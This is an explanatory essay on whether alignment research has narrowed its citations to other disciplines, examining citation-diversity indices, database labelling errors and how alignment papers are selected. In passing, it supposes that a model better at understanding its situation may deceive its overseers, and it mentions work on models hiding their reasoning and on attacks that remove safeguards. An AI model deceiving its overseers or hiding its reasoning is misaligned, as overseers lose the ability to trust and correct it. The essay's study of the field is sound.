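# Whether AI alignment researchers read less widely as their field professionalizes

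## What the question means and why it arose

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The people who began it had almost no literature of their own and borrowed heavily from philosophy, decision theory and economics. Most of those who do the work now are machine-learning researchers in company laboratories, universities and training programmes. This change, as the field has acquired salaries, conference tracks and a journal, raises the question of whether its members have stopped drawing on those earlier disciplines. If they have, some may be presenting as new ideas that an economist or a control engineer published decades ago.

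The field has no agreed boundary. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used a wider definition than the one above: research that aims to ensure that AI benefits humans, including work on governance. AI safety is a still broader label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what it covers. They write that the boundaries of a discipline "shape what researchers are expected to read and engage with". Someone who takes alignment to be a branch of machine learning, for example, will feel no duty to know the literature on how firms design incentives for managers.

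Reference lists are the only public trace of most researchers' reading, and a poor one, since people read much that they never cite and cite some works they have hardly read. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) examines the second problem. For about 35,000 pairs of an article and a work it cites, the study estimated how deeply the article engages with the work, based on where the citation appears and what purpose it serves. On a five-level scale, 64.1% of the pairs were at the lowest level and 2.4% were at the top two combined. Articles also engaged more deeply with works from their own discipline. A reference to a philosopher may therefore be only a passing mention in an introduction, and a simple count of outside references probably overstates the influence of other disciplines.

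### Markers of professionalization

Professionalization means the growth of paid jobs, training routes, dedicated venues and shared standards in a field. All of these can be dated and counted.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that technical AI safety employed the equivalent of about 300 full-time people in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The headcounts are rough guesses based on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn and published output. The later list also includes more organisations than the earlier one, so part of the doubling comes from better counting. The post acknowledges that its estimates for years such as 2015 are too high, because its model assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded. Laboratories now have standing teams, including Anthropic's Alignment Science team and Google DeepMind's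 mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. These teams are still small compared with the companies they belong to. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Training has grown faster than most other parts of the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, has supported more than 500 people since late 2021, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, its largest cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Laboratories have also set up fellowships. Anthropic's began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and OpenAI (2026) announced its own in April 2026, to run from that September to the following February.

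The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the large general AI conferences, later gave alignment a special track at its 2025 meeting and published the papers that April as a separate issue of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The track will run again in Montréal in February 2027, and its call for papers also puts shared standards in writing (AAAI, 2026). Reviewers judge papers on five criteria, including whether a paper "situate[s] itself within the field of AI Alignment" and deals with previous approaches to its problem. None of the criteria mentions other disciplines.

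The newest sign that the field is professionalizing is the Alignment Journal, which announced its founding editors in September 2026 and began inviting submissions, with plans to open to everyone in October. Its editors call alignment "inherently interdisciplinary" and especially welcome work that connects it with decision theory, mechanism design, social choice theory or moral philosophy. For now, they are unlikely to review papers on cognitive science, human-AI interaction or the societal effects of AI. They say the editorial board's expertise influences the choice of topics, so the list may change as the board grows.

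### Where the early reading came from

Kirchner and colleagues grouped the literature by the similarity of its texts and found that the oldest group was what they call alignment foundations, which consists of attempts, mostly on a web forum, to settle the basic concepts. The early texts fit this description. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, brought his discipline's way of arguing into the field with *Superintelligence* (2014). In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues asked whether an agent that maximizes a utility function would let people correct it or switch it off. The idea of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it, comes from economics and decision theory.

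A year later the emphasis had begun to shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, dealt with accidental harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. Machine-learning engineers could work on its problems with existing systems. In the same year Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot play a game whose reward only the human knows, and the robot must infer the reward from the human's actions. The framework is half game theory and half machine learning, and later authors took up the machine-learning half with more energy.

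The evidence for that comes from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers. The reviewers agree with an earlier observation that the field has concentrated on reward learning, meaning methods by which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements. They found less work on which values a system ought to have, and most of it stayed at a high conceptual level. About a quarter of the papers in the first round of analysis still cited Bostrom, an older source. But the reviewers searched only for papers that the Scopus database tags as computer science, so some of the emphasis on technical work comes from how they chose the sample.

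The field's newest documents show the same trend, with exceptions. AAAI's 2027 call asks for work on reward modelling, monitoring and controlling capable systems, attacks that remove safeguards, and interpretability, though it also includes governance and public participation. The Alignment Journal is an exception. It seeks claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and its editors decline benchmark papers without review.

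*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that statistics and probability supply methods to fields such as machine learning but receive little in return. An alignment researcher can therefore use a great deal of statistics while citing only machine-learning papers. The same may be true of economics, since utility functions are now standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In both cases, reference lists would show a decline in outside reading even where researchers still use the ideas daily.

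### Three separate questions

People who worry that alignment research has become insular usually mean several things at once. One is narrowing, a fall over time in the share, number or distance of the outside disciplines (fields other than computer science) that papers cite. Another is underuse, which means citing a literature less than some stated baseline predicts, given its relevance. A third is rediscovery, which means publishing a result as new without knowing that it is already in print.

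Whether a field's reading has narrowed can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a typical paper once cited 40 works, 10 of them from outside computer science, and now cites 80, 12 of them from outside. The share of outside works has fallen from 25% to 15%, but their number has risen. Or suppose a field consists of 20 philosophers who each draw half their references from outside computer science, and 80 engineers join who each draw a tenth from outside. The average falls from 50% to 18%, although nobody reads less widely than before. These figures are invented, but the second case is close to what one would expect of a field that has recruited mainly from machine learning. A falling average in such a field would mostly reflect hiring rather than changes in reading habits.

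Narrowing also doesn't establish that researchers underuse outside work. They may stop citing a literature because they have taken what they needed from it, or because the early citations were ornamental. Underuse can also occur without narrowing, if the share of their citations that go to other fields holds steady for a decade but they never read the literature that would have helped them most.

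The link between narrow reading and rediscovery is even less direct. Narrow reading causes no duplicated work if the unread literature contains no answers to the field's problems. Wide readers also miss relevant work, since no one can read everything that might bear on a problem. Even scientists who share a literature duplicate each other's work, and several laboratories have often made the same discovery at about the same time. To show that narrow reading leads to rediscovery, one would have to find that narrow readers repeat old results more often than wide readers who work on similar problems, which a list of repeated results cannot show by itself.

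### Two opposed expectations

The classic reason to expect narrowing comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that a maturing science develops special equipment, a private vocabulary and concepts further from common sense, and that this professionalization brings "an immense restriction of the scientist's vision". His examples are about what trained people fail to see. By the 1890s many European laboratories had the cathode-ray apparatus that produces X-rays, so other experimenters must have been making the rays for some time without knowing it. At least one of them saw the glow before Röntgen did but didn't recognize its significance. Scientists also investigated uranium repeatedly for almost five years without recognizing fission, partly because chemists chose tests for the heavy elements they expected to find.

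Kuhn attributed much of this restriction to training. He wrote that students of the natural sciences work from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate study and seldom read the original literature. He called this education narrow and rigid, perhaps more so than any other except in orthodox theology.

He also thought it extremely effective, though people who cite him often leave this out. A group that has stopped arguing about first principles can concentrate on details. Its members write for colleagues who share their standards, so they can finish one problem and go on to the next. Precision even helps them notice the unexpected, because only someone who knows exactly what should happen can tell that something has gone wrong. On this view, getting good at something requires some narrowing. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model is hiding its reasoning will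 usually learn more from last month's interpretability papers than from the philosophy of deception.

It is uncertain how far this applies to alignment. Kuhn was describing sciences with a settled paradigm, a common framework of problems and accepted solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that alignment still had no unifying paradigm. Kuhn also attributed part of the efficiency to scientists' freedom to pick problems they expect to solve, whereas engineers and doctors must often take on a problem because it is urgent. Alignment researchers are closer to the doctors, so their field may have the drawbacks of narrow reading but gain less speed from it. The training also differs, since a MATS fellow spends twelve weeks on a research project with a mentor, without years of textbooks beforehand. That could restrict a newcomer's reading too, but through the mentor's agenda.

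The opposing expectation is that growth brings people from more disciplines into the field. The Alignment Project, a funding programme, says progress "won't come from one discipline alone". Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the 60 successful projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. OpenAI's fellowship invites social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction. Anthropic's fellowship now includes a track on economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice. Many successful MATS fellows have come from mathematics, physics or policy research.

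Knowing who enters the field does not settle what they cite once they are in it. An economist who joins may bring economics along, or may learn to write for reviewers who expect alignment papers in the reference list. Kuhn's book suggests how both expectations could be right. When a science gains breadth, he wrote, it does so mainly by adding specialties, and the scope of any single specialty need not widen. Alignment research as a whole could therefore cite more disciplines every year while each researcher cites fewer.

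### The missing series and what stands in for it

The direct way to find out whether alignment researchers read less widely than they used to would be to count the disciplines their papers cite each year. No published count of this kind has been found. The available evidence comes from neighbouring fields, ties between researchers other than citations, and single cases.

Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. In natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, researchers have measured a decline in references to other disciplines. Yet *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that the disciplinary mix of references stayed largely unchanged over time across the subfields it compared. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared 573,126 citation links with the pattern expected if authors chose what to cite at random. Between 2022 and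 2024, researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as random choice would predict. This is strong evidence that these communities are insular, but only weak evidence that they are becoming more so, because the pattern was much the same in the earlier periods studied. The comparison is also between communities within computer science, so it doesn't show whether researchers read work from other disciplines, such as economics.

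Co-authorship is another indirect measure of reading. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety, which centres on the risks of very capable systems, or within ethics, which centres on present harms such as bias. This split would affect what researchers read if they learn of unfamiliar work mainly through colleagues, as they plausibly may, but they can also closely read work by people they have never written with.

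Identifying rediscovery requires a different kind of evidence. Someone has to compare an alignment result with the earlier publication it resembles, judge whether the findings are the same, and find out whether the alignment researchers knew about the earlier work.

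## How reference lists are turned into a measure of breadth

Measuring how widely a field's researchers read requires collecting the field's papers, extracting their references, labeling each cited work with a field, counting the labels, reducing the counts to an index and comparing the index across years. Even collecting the papers is hard for alignment, because the field's boundary is vague. The later steps involve awkward choices in any field, and some of those choices can change the result.

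In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) measured the breadth of citations in natural language processing. They took about 77,000 papers from the field's main archive, traced 3.1 million citations from them, sorted the cited works into 23 fields and proposed the Citation Field Diversity Index (CFDI). Their method is the obvious one to copy for alignment.

### Extracting and labelling references

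Wahle and colleagues used Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers run by the Allen Institute for AI. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how software finds the bibliography in a paper's PDF, splits it into entries and links each entry to a record by an approximate match of title and authors. Any such system misses some references. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) examined papers that appear in all three databases and found that OpenAlex, which is free, had not linked to a record about six references per paper that the two commercial databases counted.

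A classifier then assigns fields to each work based on its title and abstract. To train it, the Allen Institute's staff labelled whole journals and conferences by hand and gave every paper the label of its venue. A philosophical paper presented at a machine-learning conference would probably have been labelled as computer science in the training data.

OpenAlex starts from citations instead. According to its *Topics* page, it grouped works that often cite each other into 4,516 topics and placed each topic in one of 26 fields. A model assigns new works to topics using their title, abstract, citations and journal name. This could lead a study to undercount borrowing between fields. If machine-learning researchers are the main readers of an economics paper, the citation links may place it in a machine-learning topic, and citing it would then not count as borrowing from economics.

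OpenAlex also gives each work a single primary field. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, mentions an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose classification doesn't include law.

Semantic Scholar can label a work with several fields, and studies count these labels differently. Wahle and colleagues give each field a full citation. *SciEvo* (2024), which presents a dataset of two million papers, splits the citation equally among the fields. Suppose a paper cites eight works labelled only as computer science and two labelled as both computer science and philosophy. Full counting gives philosophy 2 citations out of 12, and splitting gives it 1 out of 10. CFDI, defined below, is 0.28 with full counting and 0.18 with splitting. It is 0 in a database that allows only one label per work and labels those two works as computer science.

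### Shares, totals and CFDI

The simplest measure is the outside share, the proportion of references that go to fields other than the paper's own. For a computer-science paper it is

$$\text{outside share} = 1 - p_{\text{CS}}$$

where $p_{\text{CS}}$ is the share of references that go to computer science. The measure takes no account of how the outside references are distributed. A paper scores the same whether they all go to mathematics or to ten different disciplines.

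CFDI uses the share $p_f$ of every field $f$:

$$\text{CFDI} = 1 - \sum_f p_f^2$$

The measure of breadth is the probability that two references picked at random from a list belong to different fields. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. The measure is 0 when all references belong to one field, and with 23 fields it cannot exceed about 0.96.

To see how the two measures behave, suppose alignment papers contained 100 references in total in an early period and 1,000 in a later one.

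| Field cited | Early references | Early share | Later references | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50 | 50% | 850 | 85% |
| Philosophy | 20 | 20% | 30 | 3% |
| Economics | 15 | 15% | 30 | 3% |
| Psychology | 10 | 10% | 50 | 5% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 5% | 40 | 4% |

The squared early shares (0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025) add up to 0.325, so CFDI is 0.675. For the later shares, it is about 0.27. The outside share also falls, from 50% to 15%, so both measures show a sharp narrowing. Yet the number of fields cited stayed at five, and every outside discipline gained citations, with philosophy rising from 20 to 30 and psychology from 10 to 50. The share is the better measure of how much philosophy figures in the typical alignment paper, but the rise in total citations should reassure anyone who fears that nobody in the field reads philosophy any more.

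When one field dominates, as in alignment, CFDI changes little as citations shift among the smaller fields, because the dominant field's squared share accounts for nearly the whole sum. If all 30 philosophy citations in the later period had gone to economics instead, CFDI would have fallen only from 0.272 to 0.270. The formula also ignores which field is which, so a literature with 85% of its references in philosophy and 3% in computer science would score 0.27 too. The index is therefore of little use without the counts for each discipline.

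The score also depends on how finely the classification divides knowledge. Suppose the later period's 85% consists of 45% machine learning and 40% other computer science. If these count as two fields, CFDI rises from 0.27 to 0.63, even though the citations are the same. *Analyzing Journal Category Assignment Using a Paper-level Classification System* (2023) found in real data that the measured diversity of the same journal varied with the fineness of the categories. Scores from studies that use different category systems can't be compared.

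### Allowing for distance

A computer scientist who cites mathematics has not gone as far afield as one who cites moral philosophy, but CFDI treats them alike. The Rao–Stirling index weights each pair of fields by the distance between them:

$$\text{RS} = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $d_{ij}$ runs from 0 for identical fields to 1 for completely unrelated ones. If every two different fields were at distance 1, the Rao–Stirling score would equal CFDI. A paper that divides its references equally between computer science and mathematics has a CFDI of 0.5, and so does one that divides them equally between computer science and philosophy. If computer science is at distance 0.2 from mathematics and 0.9 from philosophy, the two papers' Rao–Stirling scores are 0.10 and 0.45.

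The weighting also makes the choice of categories less important. Cassi, Champeimont and colleagues (2017), in *Analysing Institutions Interdisciplinarity by Extensive Use of Rao-Stirling Diversity Index*, give an upper bound on how much merging two close categories can change the index. If machine learning and the rest of computer science are 0.1 apart, treating them as one field or two changes the later score by less than 0.07, compared with 0.36 for CFDI.

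A Rao–Stirling score depends on the distances assigned between fields. Researchers usually derive these from citation data, treating two fields as close if they cite similar literature, but they can calculate them in several ways. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, compared two common versions on 224 subject categories. The resulting scores, averaged over the papers in each category, had a correlation of only 0.18. In one version, most pairs of fields were between 0.95 and 1 apart, so differences in distance had little effect on the scores. Because the choice of method matters this much, a Rao–Stirling score is hard to interpret unless the study also publishes its distances.

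Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, raise a different objection, that the index mixes up the number of fields with the evenness of the references among them. When Leydesdorff and others applied it to the patents of twenty cities, Rotterdam and Jerusalem came out as more diverse than Shanghai and Paris. Their alternative multiplies three separate measures: the fraction of available fields that appear, the evenness of the distribution, and the average distance between fields. It ranks Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth. This ranking is more plausible, but its agreement with the researchers' expectations is only weak evidence that the index is valid.

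Wang, Mack and colleagues (2021), in *A bibliometric analysis of citation diversity in accessibility and HCI research*, studied research on technology for disabled people with a related measure, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity index:

$$\text{LCDI} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j}$$

This measure uses similarity $s_{ij}$ in place of distance. The score is 1 when all references share a field and 2 when they divide equally between two fields with nothing in common, so it can be read as an effective number of fields. Wang and colleagues calculated similarity from a hierarchy of subjects as $1/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of levels up to a common parent. This method is easy to reproduce but crude, because it gives developmental psychology the same similarity to computer vision as to physical therapy if both pairs share a parent only at the top of the hierarchy.

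### Comparing one literature with others

Nothing in these indices indicates how much outside reading would be enough. For that, Wahle and colleagues compare a literature with others. Their outgoing relative citational prominence is the share of its citations that go to field $f$, minus the average share that $f$ receives across all fields:

$$\text{ORCP}(f) = X(f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(f)$$

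$X(f)$ is the share in the literature under study, $Y_i(f)$ is the share in field $i$, and $N$ is the number of fields, here 23. A negative score means the literature cites $f$ less than the average field does.

The average gives every field equal weight, although Semantic Scholar holds about ninety times as many papers in medicine as in geography. It also includes $f$ itself, which raises the average because every field cites itself heavily. Suppose philosophers give 60% of their citations to philosophy and the other 22 fields give it 1% each. The average is then about 3.6%. The later alignment papers in the example, at 3%, score −0.6 percentage points and so appear to neglect philosophy, even though they cite it three times as often as any of those 22 fields.

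A ratio corrects for the size of fields in another way. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* divides the number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if citations were matched at random, with each field's total citations given and received kept the same. If philosophy receives 2% of all citations, 1,000 random references would include 20 to philosophy. The later alignment papers have 30, a ratio of 1.5, so they cite philosophy more than expected by this measure, even though 30 is too few by the other.

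Random matching is also a strange standard for reading, because nobody chooses references at random. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, found that the physical sciences supply about 35% of references in the Web of Science, a large commercial index, but roughly 80% of those in physical-science papers. By this standard, physicists look insular, as do researchers in nearly every other field. When Bradley and colleagues shuffled references at random across the whole index, the number of philosophy references in a set of papers on metabolism rose from 1 to 661. That increase doesn't mean biochemists had overlooked 660 relevant works of philosophy, because a random baseline accounts for the size of a literature but not its relevance, which has to be shown separately.

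### Pooled and per-paper scores

The worked example pooled all the references from a period. Computing the index for each paper and averaging the results may give a very different answer. If ten papers with equally long reference lists each cite a single, different field, each paper scores 0, so the average is 0. In the pooled references, each field has a share of 0.1, so CFDI is 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. If each paper instead cited all ten fields equally, the pooled score would still be 0.9, but the average would rise to 0.9.

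The per-paper average is closer to what individual researchers read, while the pooled score is closer to what the community reads as a whole. Kuhn's idea was that a science gains breadth by adding specialties, each of which stays narrow. If so, the pooled score would hold steady or rise while the per-paper average stayed low or fell. A study has to report both figures to test this.

Cassi and colleagues show that the gap between the pooled score and the average score of individual papers equals the diversity between papers, if every paper has equal weight and the distances meet a geometric condition. They applied this to neuroscience at French universities. Grenoble 1's pooled score was not significantly different from the national figure, but its individual papers drew on a more diverse mix of fields than French papers in general and differed less from one another.

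Averaging papers' scores instead of pooling their references can change a field's rank a lot. In Wang and Schneider's data, mathematics ranked 221st of 224 categories by the average Rao–Stirling score of its papers, and 79th by the pooled score with the same distances. The choice also affects how to read Wahle and colleagues, who report an overall CFDI of 0.57 for language processing and say that 81.8% of its citations go to computer science. With that share, a pooled calculation can't give a CFDI above 0.33, even if the remaining citations are spread evenly. The two figures must come from different ways of aggregating, and anyone who repeats the method on alignment papers should state which one they use.

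Per-paper averages are also biased, because short reference lists score low by chance. If papers drew their references at random from the early mix in the table, they would average 0.61 with ten references each and 0.66 with forty. The average would therefore rise as lists grew longer, even if nobody's preferences changed. Multiplying each score by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of references, removes this bias. A more common precaution is to leave out papers with fewer than ten references, as *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) does. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) also requires at least half of a paper's references to have labels.

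Small samples make comparisons between years less certain, and alignment's first years would be a small sample. In the French study, the standard error was three times as large for a university with 158 papers as for one with 1,391.

### How labelling errors move the index

Wahle and colleagues report that Semantic Scholar's labels are 86% accurate. MacMillan and Feldman describe the test behind this figure in *New open source field of study classifier S2FOS*. Annotators listed every field they considered reasonable for each of 500 papers, and the classifier counted as right if any of its labels was on the list. By the same test, the older Microsoft labels that Wang and colleagues used were right 74% of the time. The test is lenient, since a philosophy paper labeled both philosophy and computer science passes even if the second label is wrong. A sample of 500 papers from all of science also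 probably includes only a handful from philosophy, so accuracy for that field could be much higher or lower.

*Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) cites an accuracy of 53% for the OpenAlex model's first choice of topic, or 72% when a paper's record is complete. OpenAlex had not reported accuracy for its 26 broad fields, but it is presumably a good deal higher, because many papers assigned the wrong topic will still be in the right field.

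The effect of classification errors on the index depends on their direction. If the classifier moves a tenth of computer-science references to the other four fields in equal parts, the later score in the worked example rises from 0.27 to 0.40, but the early one rises only from 0.675 to 0.71. The later score changes more because computer science makes up a larger share of the later references. These errors would hide nearly a quarter of the decline, even though the error rate is the same in both periods.

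Many works have no label. In 2023 Semantic Scholar had none for 60 million of its 205 million papers, and in mid-2026 OpenAlex had no topic for about 12% of its works. Most studies drop such references. Calatrava Moreno, Auzinger and Werthner (2016), in *On the uncertainty of interdisciplinarity measurements due to incomplete bibliographic data*, argue that this understates diversity, and they compute the lowest and highest scores that the missing labels would allow. For example, a paper with eight references to computer science and two unlabelled ones has a CFDI of 0 if the two are dropped, but 0.34 if they belong to two other fields. Calatrava Moreno and colleagues narrow the range by excluding far-fetched assignments, such as zoology and Slavic literature for a paper that otherwise cites only computer science.

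In a study of change over time, the worst errors are those that differ between periods. The *bitnet classifier explorer* relabelled millions of papers because OpenAlex's labels become less reliable for work published between 1900 and 2000. Much of the decision theory and economics that early alignment writers drew on dates from that century. Suppose researchers kept to the early mix throughout, but the classifier mistook a fifth of their outside references for computer science in one period and none in the other. CFDI would be 0.59 in the period with errors and 0.675 in the other, entirely because of the classifier. Labelling a few hundred references from each period by hand would be an easy way to catch this.

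## Which papers count as alignment research and what their references leave out

A study that counts the wrong papers could get the trend wrong even if it labels every reference correctly. Alignment researchers write conference papers, preprints, forum posts and company reports. These outlets carry different kinds of work, and their relative importance has changed since the field began.

### The 2022 baseline

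The best historical baseline is the dataset that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for technical discussion, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They added 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 manuscripts from elsewhere and 23 books. For comparison, they gathered about 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,679 arXiv papers that the alignment papers cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

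Their analysis used only the forum and arXiv, where output rose from under 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Some of that growth may reflect the forum's opening in 2018. A language model converted each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and an algorithm grouped articles with similar texts into five clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters and their names.

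| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning and respecting human preferences | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment | arXiv |
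| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the move to advanced AI | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources supplied only 2,845 articles, so the sizes probably come from a different version of the dataset.

Forum posts made up three-quarters of the articles from the two sources. Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a study limited to arXiv would miss most of the theory. Theorists probably cited more philosophy and decision theory than experimenters did. If so, that study would underestimate how widely the field once read and miss part of any narrowing.

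A few people also wrote much of the theory. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 articles on foundations. The average breadth of early references could therefore change just because one prolific author posted less often.

Kirchner and colleagues started from out-of-date bibliographies, which made the number of arXiv papers appear to fall after 2019. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.75, which means that if you pick one alignment paper and one cited paper at random, the classifier has a 75% chance of scoring the alignment paper higher, compared with 50% for guessing. They then ran the classifier on arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand, and the apparent decline disappeared.

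The number of accepted papers that belong can't be calculated from an AUC alone, because it also depends on how rare alignment papers are. If 500 of 10,000 papers concern alignment, and a classifier accepts half of those and 15% of the rest, it accepts 250 alignment papers and 1,425 others. The real classifier probably did better, since ordinary AI papers should be easier to reject than works that alignment researchers cite, but some of the 4,621 accepted papers are surely mistakes.

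The training examples create another problem for a study of citations. The classifier learned to reject papers that resemble the arXiv papers alignment researchers cite. Most of those are probably about machine learning, so the classifier may also exclude alignment work written in the usual style of that field. Such work is the least likely to cite other disciplines, so leaving it out would make citations in recent years look broader than they were.

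### Where other studies draw the line

Kirchner and colleagues built on Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which admitted works "motivated by, and substantively informing" the safety of transformative AI. Motives are hard to judge from a paper. In the discussion under *TAI safety bibliographic database*, one compiler called the papers of Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, very borderline, because they would probably exist even if nobody did research to make transformative AI safe. Selecting papers by motive favours members of the original community. If later entrants have more ordinary motives, the bibliography leaves out their papers and misses any narrowing in what researchers read that their arrival caused.

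Studies of conference proceedings usually select papers by subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* started with 102,329 papers and used 216 keywords to reduce them to 11,831. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of those about safety, but their false-positive rate for safety was 41%. A language model then screened titles and abstracts and removed nearly half of the remaining papers. Its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators. But this step couldn't recover papers that the keywords had missed, which may include those that describe an alignment problem in another discipline's vocabulary, and a study of outside reading needs to include them.

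In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied how safety research deals with racism. They used language models instead of keywords to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety. Their definition of safety covers only work on highly capable systems. Of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classified as safety, they classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Two different models applying Silva and Oduro's definitions gave the same classification for 95% of papers, so most of the difference between the studies must come from the definitions.

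The same data can suggest a decline in theory, though only theory's share of papers fell. Agent foundations, the study of idealized agents and the part of the field closest to decision theory, accounted for six of the 34 safety papers Silva and Oduro found in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of the 1,282 they found in 2025 (0.6%). They write that it almost disappeared, but theorists published about as much at these conferences as before while the rest of the field grew.

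*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, found 9 safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Organisations and funders that the post lists as active in safety were involved in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the study could retrieve. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the field's own institutions, and if references in this corpus became narrower, the newcomers might account for all of the change.

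Citations offer another way to find a field's papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, groups publications into clusters according to their citation links. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used these clusters to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a later study of trustworthy AI, which kept the 18 clusters where at least a quarter of the papers matched its keywords. Unlike a keyword search, this method finds relevant papers that never use the expected terms. But it is a poor way to measure outside reading, because an alignment paper that mostly cites economics will tend to land in an economics cluster, and the study will lose the papers that draw most on other fields.

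The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, also tracks AI safety research, using a trained classifier and a deliberately broad definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, while Silva and Oduro counted 320 from 2020 to 2023. Only part of the difference comes from ETO's broader definition, because ETO also covers far more publications.

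Systematic reviews search databases by a fixed rule and then read the results. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", followed citation links from 11 influential papers, and reduced 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers in data, a subject with few ties to philosophy. The databases cover many disciplines, which helps in finding work outside computer science. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out the forums and most preprints, and with them much of the early theory.

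### One name for several aims

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that "AI alignment" names at least three aims. Task reliability means a system does what its developers want. Social judiciousness means the system's use doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means a very capable system doesn't pursue ends that are bad for people. These aims can conflict. For example, a model that understands its own situation better may make fewer mistakes but also be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, serve more than one aim.

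Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on AI takeover around 2016, after which other researchers adopted it for their own concerns, including how well language models follow instructions. A citation study that selected papers by this phrase would therefore cover different topics over time. The share of references to philosophy would probably fall even if everyone who studied takeover kept reading as before.

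If alignment means making systems pursue what their designers or users intend, it includes task reliability and much of takeover avoidance. It excludes most research on harms from systems that work as intended, such as a recommendation system that maximizes clicks and leaves its users addicted. The boundary is defensible, but people who study these harms probably cite more sociology and law than most alignment researchers, so excluding them makes the field's reading look narrower.

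### What reference lists leave out

Many forum posts have no bibliography. Writers link to a source or just name an idea, so software that looks for a reference list finds nothing. If these writers move from forums to conferences, their sources are counted for the first time, and the field appears to read more widely.

Omitting cited forum posts from a database causes the opposite error. Suppose an early paper cites 20 computer-science papers, 10 works of philosophy and 10 forum posts by alignment researchers. If the posts count as the field's own literature, 25% of the paper's references come from outside the field. Without the posts, the share is 33%. If later papers cite fewer posts, the error shrinks, which makes any narrowing look larger than it was.

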